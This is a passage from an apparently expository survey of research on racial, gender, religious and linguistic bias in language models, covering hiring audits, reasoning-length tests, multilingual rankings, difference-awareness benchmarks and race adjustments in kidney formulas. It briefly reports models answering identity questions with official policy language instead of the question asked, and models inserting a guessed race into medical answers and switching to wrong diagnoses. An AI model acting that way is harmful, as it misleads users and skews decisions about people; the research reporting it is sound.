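Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, ran the most direct test so far. They gave ten matched pairs of base and aligned models a series of choices between two candidates, covering 177 American occupations. Each CV stated the candidate's race, gender and disability status. The candidates also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers could estimate how much weight the models gave to each detail:

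log odds of choosing the first candidate = Σ weight × difference between the candidates

The weight on being Black rose by 413%. In the base models, being Black raised a candidate's odds by about 2%, and in the aligned models by about 10%. This is what the overcorrection hypothesis predicts, but the weights on most other details rose too:

| Detail in the CV | Weight, base | Weight, aligned | Multiplied by |
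|---|---|---|---|
| Black rather than White | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Grades one standard deviation higher | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |

A rival explanation is therefore that post-training makes models more sensitive to everything in a prompt. Being Black had the same effect as ten or eleven months of extra education in the base models and about a year in the aligned ones, which is a small change. The weight on race in the base models is also so close to zero that the true weight in the aligned models could be anywhere from about three to ten times as large. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) supports this explanation by analogy. It reports that base models almost never changed an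 answer to follow a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, and that aligned models had a much stronger internal direction for such cues.

Greater sensitivity would amplify any leaning the base model already had. The base models slightly favoured Black candidates and slightly penalised disabled ones, and both leanings grew. If this explanation is right, the preference for Black candidates began in the training text. That would be a little surprising, since employers in field experiments respond positively to Black applicants 32% less often than to equally qualified White ones. But models learn from what people write about hiring, which may differ from what employers do.

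Wang and colleagues attribute the worse result for disabled candidates to the content of post-training. They examined about 110,000 safety examples used to train Olmo-3, whose developers publish all their training data. Examples advocating equal standing were 40% rarer for disabled people than for racial groups. This fits the overcorrection hypothesis, but a comparison of three groups (disability, race and gender) in one model's data cannot establish the cause. The disability penalty also grew less than the weights on qualifications did.

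The wording of the job advertisement can also reverse the gap. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, inclusive wording led most models to score non-White candidates higher than White ones, by up to 2.03 points for Gemma 3. When the wording hinted at exclusion, Mistral scored non-White candidates 1.27 points lower than White ones. A fixed bonus from post-training would not explain these differences, because it would not depend on the advertisement's wording.

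There is strong evidence that post-training changes how models respond to race, but only modest evidence that developers overcorrected. To test whether overcorrection explains the results, a developer could post-train two copies of one base model, leaving the examples about discrimination out of one copy's training data. If both copies favoured Black candidates equally, overcorrection could not be the reason.

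### Reasoning before the answer

In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a 1998 psychological test, people sort words or faces into categories as fast as they can. They tend to be slower when the pairing of categories goes against a common association, for example when Black faces share a key with pleasant words. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the test for models that reason before answering.

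Researchers told each model to follow a rule, such as always sorting White names as pleasant and Black names as unpleasant, and then gave it one name to sort. In the other condition, they reversed the rule. They compared the number of tokens in the model's reasoning between the two conditions, instead of response times.

Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used more tokens for pairings that went against the stereotype in most of the ten tests. o3-mini used 53% more on average across the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the same pattern for flowers and insects, but in the three tests on race it used about 47 to 58 fewer tokens for pairings that went against the stereotype.

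The reversal might come from Claude's safety training. Its reasoning discussed the task's connection to bias 88% of the time, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning Lee and Lai could read. However, Claude mentioned the IAT by name most often when the rule went against the stereotype, where its reasoning on race was shorter, so recognising the test does not explain the result. Refusals are a better clue, because Claude refused 21% of all requests and 84% of those refusals came when the rule followed the stereotype. For o3-mini, 85% of refusals came when the rule went against it. Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main comparison, but even when Claude agreed to sort a name, it may first have written at length about whether to refuse.

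What token counts measure is debatable. A longer answer takes more computation, since every token does, but that doesn't necessarily mean the task was harder for the model. Some evidence supports a link between token counts and difficulty. In *GIM* (2026), a broad test of reasoning, essentially every model produced longer reasoning on harder questions. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that two gpt-oss models used more tokens on the kinds of arithmetic that slow people down.

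Other evidence weakens the link between the length of a model's reasoning and the difficulty of the problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested three models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles. Their reasoning grew longer as the puzzles became harder, but past a certain difficulty it grew shorter. *Performative Thinking* (2025) concludes from experiments with mazes that length depends on how much a problem differs from the model's training examples, rather than on how much computation the problem needs.

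If longer reasoning reflects unfamiliarity, it would show that some pairings are rare in the text these models learned from. That is still evidence of a stereotype in the text, but it doesn't show that a model would treat Darnell worse than Todd, because the test measures how long a model takes to apply a rule and involves no decision about a person. The token counts reported for o3-mini were also all multiples of 64, so a difference of one token could appear as 64. All five models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

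Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, studied the answers instead of their length. They asked models to match words from two lists with one of two groups, for instance career and family words with "Ben" or "Julia", and scored the result:

score = share of the first list matched as the stereotype predicts + share of the second list matched that way − 1

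A model that gave "Ben" to six of seven career words and "Julia" to five of seven family words would score 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.57. Balanced answers score 0. The researchers tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with these average scores:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
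| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced stereotyped answers in two model families and made no significant difference in the other two. Models still associated neutral words that often appear near bad news, such as "cause", with negative words just as much after reasoning. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning lets a model apply values from post-training, which cover race but not the word "cause". The stereotype about skin tone changed least, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many other meanings. This fits the finding that aligned Llama models read "black" as a colour.

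The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate in some model families than in others. The GPT comparison is between two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in more than reasoning. For Llama, reasoning meant prompting the model to think step by step. Only Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a setting that turned reasoning on or off, and they gave opposite results.

Good evidence therefore shows that reasoning can change a model's answers, but there is no general rule about the direction. Reasoning lowered Claude's scores here but widened the racial gap in how often Luna declined to judge.

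### The language of the prompt

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to predict people's scores in a maths competition and rate their authenticity from their names alone. They used 45,000 names from nine ethnic groups and wrote the prompts in English, Chinese and Thai. In the Chinese and Thai prompts, the names appeared either in the Latin alphabet or in the local script.

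For each condition, the researchers ranked the nine groups, and they compared rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

*d* is the change in a group's rank and *n* is the number of groups. ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. If one group of nine fell from first to sixth and five others each moved up a place, ρ would be 0.75.

DeepSeek's maths rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between any two conditions. Chinese names always came first and Russian names second. GPT-4o-mini's rankings depended on the script in which the names were written. The average correlation was 0.94 among conditions with Latin letters, but only 0.66 between those conditions and the ones with local scripts. When the prompt was in Thai, Chinese names came first in Latin letters and sixth in Thai letters.

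The authenticity ratings suggest in-group favouritism, a preference for the group associated with the language. GPT-4o-mini ranked Thai names last in English prompts but first in Thai prompts that used Thai script. DeepSeek also ranked them first in Thai script, six points above the average, but only fifth when the Thai prompt gave the names in Latin letters. GPT-4o-mini still ranked Thai names last at maths when everything was in Thai, so the favouritism did not extend to ability.

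Script therefore had at least as much influence as language. An audit that used only Latin letters would have missed this, even with Thai prompts. However, rankings don't show the size of the gaps, so several groups may have been close together. Some of the names came from the rosters of academic and music competitions, so they may suggest talent or wealth as well as ethnicity. There is good evidence that language and script can change the order in which one 2024 model ranks groups. *StereoTales* also found that many harmful associations in newer models were limited to one or two languages, but nobody has shown that the effect of script is general.

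### Developer and training data

GPT-4o-mini never ranked White names in the lower half for either maths or authenticity, while DeepSeek-V3 ranked Chinese names at the top for maths and White names near the bottom. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo connect this difference to the models' American and Chinese origins. With only one model from each country, any other difference between the companies could explain the results equally well.

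Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, tested more models on nine communities that live on both sides of China's southwestern border, such as the Hani, known as Akha in Thailand. In the main test, 10.1% of GPT-5.1's answers in English and 62.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers in Chinese reduced a cross-border identity to a single national one.

The models often left out facts that they got right when asked directly. For each open question, the researchers separately asked a yes-or-no question about the same cross-border tie. They scored the open answers from 4 to 12, with higher scores for describing the community across borders. The average was 8.50 when the model had answered the yes-or-no question correctly and 8.35 when it hadn't, a difference well within chance.

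One kind of distortion, which the researchers call "political substitution", appeared only in models from Chinese companies. Instead of answering a question about culture or identity, the model gives official language about minority policy. Asked whether someone could be both Chinese Jingpo and Wunpawng, DeepSeek did not answer and wrote that the Jingpo are one of China's 56 ethnic groups, which are all equal. The researchers found 14 such answers from DeepSeek and none from GPT-5.1. In a second test, they found nine from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

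All 23 distorted answers came from the two Chinese companies' models, but the comparison covers only five companies. If two of the five companies' models did this for reasons unrelated to country, there would be a one in ten chance that they were the two Chinese ones. The content of the answers makes a link with China more likely than that figure alone suggests. Distortion was uncommon even in the Chinese models, at about 7% of DeepSeek's answers and 5% of Qwen's.

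The language of the question had a separate effect. All five models, including the American ones, gave more single-nation answers when asked in Chinese than in English, possibly because Chinese has an official category for each of the nine communities. Sun, Chen and Jiang could not tell whether the political answers came from the training text or from post-training. Testing DeepSeek's base model would help, because a pattern that appeared only in the aligned version would point to post-training. Developer origin is the least well supported of the four explanations so far, because each test has covered models from so few companies.

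### Why two studies of one model can disagree

Two research teams can also reach different conclusions about the same model, often because they use different cues to signal the attribute. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compares such cues across three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues gave opposite, statistically significant results about whether Black or White users did better. A study with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time. With millions of prompts, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, so some of these reversals may matter little in practice.

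How a user signals their race can affect a model's answers more than which race they signal. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users who signalled their race in the same way, but 0.66 between users of the same race who signalled it in different ways. Dialect changed OLMo-2's answers more than it changed the other two models' answers, even though OLMo-2 never identified users as Black from their dialect.

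Results also depend on the task and the wording of the prompt. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study. The model selected candidates with Black names for interview 3.0 to 3.7 percentage points more often. The gap was 8.9 points in the original study when the prompt included text about Meta. The newer prompts replaced that text with a job description and had the model explain its reasoning. Either difference could have reduced the gap.

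Readers can also mistake a missing result for a finding of no bias. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences that models do not mention in their reasoning. In 83% of the table cells without a number, they had set the attribute aside because the model did mention it.

Finally, two studies that name the same model may not have tested the same system. A company can change a model without changing its name, and a chatbot may have hidden instructions and filters that don't apply when researchers connect to the model directly. Some models also vary more than others from run to run. Sun, Chen and Jiang asked each factual question three times at a temperature of zero. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer every time to 98% of the English questions, but DeepSeek did so for only 72% of the Chinese ones.

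Before comparing two results, it helps to check the following:

- Did both studies use the same kind of cue, and could the model tell which group it signalled?
- Was the decision the same, and did the model accept a similar share of people?
- Which language and script did the prompts use, and what else did they contain, such as text about an employer or a warning against bias?
- Which exact version did each study test, when, and with how much reasoning?
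- What was the comparison: another group, no description or a placebo?
- How did the researchers count refusals and other missing answers?
- Is the gap larger than the difference between two identical runs, and does it survive correction for the number of tests?
- Are both gaps in the same unit? A change in rank or in the number of tokens cannot be converted into a difference in interview rates.

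## When should an answer depend on ethnicity or religion?

Some questions have different right answers for different people. An observant Muslim who asks a chatbot to check a shopping list would want to know that the marshmallows may contain pork gelatine, but most Methodists would not care. An American clothing store that bans headwear can forbid an applicant to wear a baseball cap to an interview, but normally has to make an exception for a hijab. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the headwear example and also reports that Google's Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, a white English actor, for the role of the last emperor of China.

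By contrast, a bank should give a Muslim and a Methodist the same loan decision if they have the same income, debts and credit history. A counterfactual swap of religion should therefore clearly change the shopping list but not the loan decision. An audit that counted every difference as bias would wrongly flag the useful warning about gelatine.

### Testing for both kinds of mistake

Wang and colleagues use the term "difference awareness" for a model's ability to treat groups differently. They divide bias tests into three types. Descriptive tests cover facts, such as which religious groups could argue for asylum because of persecution in a particular country. Normative tests cover value judgments, such as who should get a job. Correlation tests measure associations, for example by having a model complete "The woman worked as". They don't specify whether the output should match the world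 as it is or as it should be. Of 37 earlier bias tests for language models, 32 treated differences between groups as a fault.

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) shows why correlation tests are hard to interpret. The researchers asked each of six models 30 times to invent an American chief executive. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women, compared with 33% of real American chief executives and about half of the population. The prompt does not determine which of these two figures is the right comparison. For an ordinary request, the researchers prefer to compare with the population, because the current workforce partly reflects discrimination and barriers to entry. They accept that a different standard could apply to a historical reconstruction.

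Wang and colleagues wrote eight tests of 2,000 questions each, all either descriptive or normative. Half the questions in each test require a distinction between two groups, and half do not. One that does asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party: a Lakota person, a white American or neither. One that does not, from the same test, asks which of two equally experienced people should give a talk on podcasting.

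They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none is called for)

Suppose a model picks the right group in all 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, but also picks a group in the 1,000 that don't. It scores 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness. A model that picks a group in only 100 questions, correctly each time, scores 0.1 for difference awareness and 1 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores about 0.33 on both.

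In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two older bias tests, including BBQ, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

A low score is easier to interpret on the descriptive tests, where a wrong answer about asylum law, for example, is a factual error, than on the normative ones. The question in one normative test is whether there should be extra efforts to recruit Black or White Americans into an occupation, and the correct answer is "Black Americans" where they are underrepresented. A model that consistently opposed affirmative action would score zero for difference awareness on this test, even if it knew all the employment figures. Wang and colleagues let users choose the tests whose values they share, and advise against averaging the eight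 scores.

### When instructions against bias backfire

Wang and colleagues also tested three of the larger models with four prompts meant to reduce bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that correctly answers that women are overrepresented in an occupation might say that neither sex is overrepresented when told to be fair.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the normative tests on newer models. After each answer, they asked the question again and told the model to make sure its answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. The table shows difference awareness before and after this instruction.

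| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which assumption is more harmful | 17% → 0% | 38% → 39% | 42% → 7% |
| Which phrase is more harmful | 27% → 9% | 13% → 51% | 50% → 26% |
| Affirmative action | 77% → 5% | 12% → 5% | 29% → 20% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% → 2% | 56% → 28% | 63% → 24% |

Luna's overall accuracy on the affirmative action test dropped only from 60% to 52% after the instruction, despite its steep fall on the cases that called for extra help. Before the instruction, Luna also recommended extra help for one group in more than half of the cases that did not call for it, and afterwards it never did. The instruction mostly replaced these unwarranted recommendations with failures to recommend help where it was warranted.

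The models had to answer with a single letter, so these results may not apply to models that reason before answering. The wording of the prompt can also affect results. According to *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), one Qwen model's difference awareness varied by 7 to 11 points between prompts on three of the descriptive tests. Most of the changes in the table are larger than that. The instruction does not always make results worse, since GLM improved on harmful phrases.

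Zhang and colleagues think models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is a simpler rule. They therefore had models decide whether group membership mattered before answering. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. On affirmative action, however, Luna decided that group membership mattered in 97% of the questions, when it did in only half, and its overall accuracy was again only 52%. Accuracy rose to 86% when the researchers supplied the correct first decision, so most of Luna's errors came from misjudging when group membership mattered. The prompt may have contributed to these errors, since it described a principle of helping the least advantaged.

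A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. In *DART* (2026), Pan, Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a larger model's explanations to judge whether a question calls for a distinction between groups. Accuracy rose from 39% to about 68%, but the explanations became more harmful in 27% of the test cases. In one example, the trained model correctly answered that a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but its explanation included the claim that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". Further training on safer explanations reduced such cases by 73%.

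### Three positions on a hiring decision

Suppose Darnell, who is Black, and Todd, who is White, apply to a software company with identical CVs. One position is that a model should never use race or religion, so it would give both men the same score. This rule is easy to state and check, and it does not rely on the model to judge which differences matter, which Luna did badly. The main objection is that the rule ignores context. For example, it would stop the diocese from preferring a Catholic to teach Catholicism. Stanford Law School's *AI's Fairness Problem* gives the example of a screening tool that cannot distinguish leading a group called "Black in AI" from leading one called "White in AI".

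A second position allows a model to use an attribute only when it is relevant evidence or the law allows it. Darnell and Todd would still get the same score, because race is not evidence of programming skill when their CVs are identical. The diocese could have its Catholic director. This approach fits both the facts and the legal exceptions, but "relevant" needs a limit, because a lender could call race relevant if it improved predictions of repayment. A defender could reply that decision-makers should use direct information, such as a work sample or repayment record, when it is available, but this doesn't settle cases where that information is missing or poor.

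The third position is that a model should use the attribute to offset disadvantage. If past exclusion has left few Black engineers in the industry, the company could prefer Darnell. Wang and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Treating people equally after an unequal start can preserve the inequality. But race is a rough measure of one person's disadvantage. Darnell's parents might be surgeons, and Todd might be the first in his family to finish school. Preferring Darnell would also disadvantage Todd for past exclusion he did not cause, and the law may forbid it.

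The gaps in favour of Black candidates in some hiring experiments do not clearly fit this third position. The gaps changed in size when the text about the employer changed, although the candidates' disadvantages stayed the same. An employer who wanted to offset disadvantage would need to choose the size of the preference openly and have a reason for it.

### Race in medical formulas

Medicine has a longer record of using race as evidence. Doctors use a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Black participants in the research behind the standard American formulas had higher creatinine on average, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* calls this explanation a conjecture. Two formulas nevertheless raised the estimates for Black patients, one by 21.2% and the other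 by 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration rate equations*.

Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the second formula gives the White patient an estimate of 55. It gives the Black patient 55 × 1.159, or about 64. Estimates below 60 can indicate chronic kidney disease, so only the White patient would fall below the threshold. The formula fails a swap test by design, because its estimate changes when only the patient's race changes.

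Critics argued that the adjustment delayed Black patients' diagnoses, referrals and access to transplants. It also had no clear rule for people with one Black parent. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that a task force from two American kidney organisations compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function between September 2020 and June 2021. A formula without race followed in 2021. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that dropping the multiplier from the older formula would classify about 981,000 more Black adults as having chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%.

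Similarly, an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that doctors should stop considering race when interpreting lung tests, partly because lung disease in Black patients often went undiagnosed, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the new kidney formula unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and pharmacy organisations were still calling for race-free estimates in decisions about medication.

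The dispute is over whether patients with the same blood test or patients with the same kidney function should get the same estimate. A race-free formula does the first. But if Black patients have higher creatinine at the same level of kidney function, it will give them lower estimates than White patients whose kidneys work equally well. In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) defends the old adjustment on this ground, arguing that it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same directly measured function. He also projects that the new formula would remove the diagnosis from 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults. Direct measurement would avoid the conflict, but it involves infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, which is less practical for routine care.

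Someone who would never use race would choose the race-free formula. Someone who would use it only as evidence has to decide whether Williams is right about accuracy, and whether a category as broad as "Black" is good enough evidence about one patient's kidneys. Someone who wants to offset disadvantage would probably also drop the multiplier, because earlier diagnosis gives Black patients earlier access to treatment. But an estimate that is too low can also harm patients, for example by leading to a wrong dose of medicine.

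A family history of bowel cancer is an important warning sign, but the quality of this information varies by race. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found that adding race to a risk formula improved its predictions and increased the share of Black people in the high-risk group. In this case, both the evidence and the aim of offsetting disadvantage favour using race, and banning its use could leave some Black patients without early screening.

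Leaving race out does not guarantee equal care either. In a 2019 case, an algorithm that did not use race selected patients for extra care based on their past use of health services. Black patients had used fewer services because they had worse access to them, so the algorithm passed over some who were sicker than the White patients it selected.

Language models can also bring in an attribute that nobody mentioned. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) added one sentence about equity to medical exam questions. Across 47 models, the share of answers that mentioned unstated characteristics, most often race or wealth, rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. Most of these additions were harmless general statements, but in 2.4% of all answers they changed the model's choice, nearly always to a wrong one. In one case, Claude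 Sonnet 4.6 considered disease rates among Black and Hispanic women and switched to the wrong diagnosis, although the question never stated the patient's race. None of the three positions supports this, because a race the model has only guessed cannot be evidence or a reason for extra help.

### What each position expects from a swap

The same swap result can be a pass under one position and a failure under another:

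| Position | Darnell and Todd, identical CVs | Black and White patients, identical blood tests | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the attribute | No gap | No gap | Any gap larger than the noise floor |
| Use it as evidence or on a legal ground | No gap | A gap only if it makes the estimates more accurate | A gap without such a ground, or no gap where there is one |
| Use it to offset disadvantage | A gap in Darnell's favour may be right | No adjustment that delays Black patients' care | A gap that adds to disadvantage, or no gap where a correction is due |

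Only the first position therefore makes a zero gap the target for every question. Under the other two, someone has to decide what the gap should be before running the test. That can be hard, as the uneven advice on changing religion showed.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built this decision into a training method. They assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the answers should match, should differ or could do either. Ordinary training with a reward model made a small Qwen model more helpful, but also increased differences where the answers should have matched. One cause was that the reward model, on average, scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a White person or a man.

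Their best method rewrites each answer for the other person and scores both answers under the same prompt, so any difference in scores comes from the answers rather than the reward model's reaction to the prompt. This slowed the growth of unwanted differences but did not prevent it. When they applied the method only to pairs that should match, the answers that should differ did not get worse.

Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute the labels, and plan to publish the pairs without their scoring rubrics. For example, a supporter and an opponent of affirmative action could label the same pair of job applications differently. The supporter would also need to specify how large the gap should be, because a preference of one point or of fifty would fit the label "should differ".
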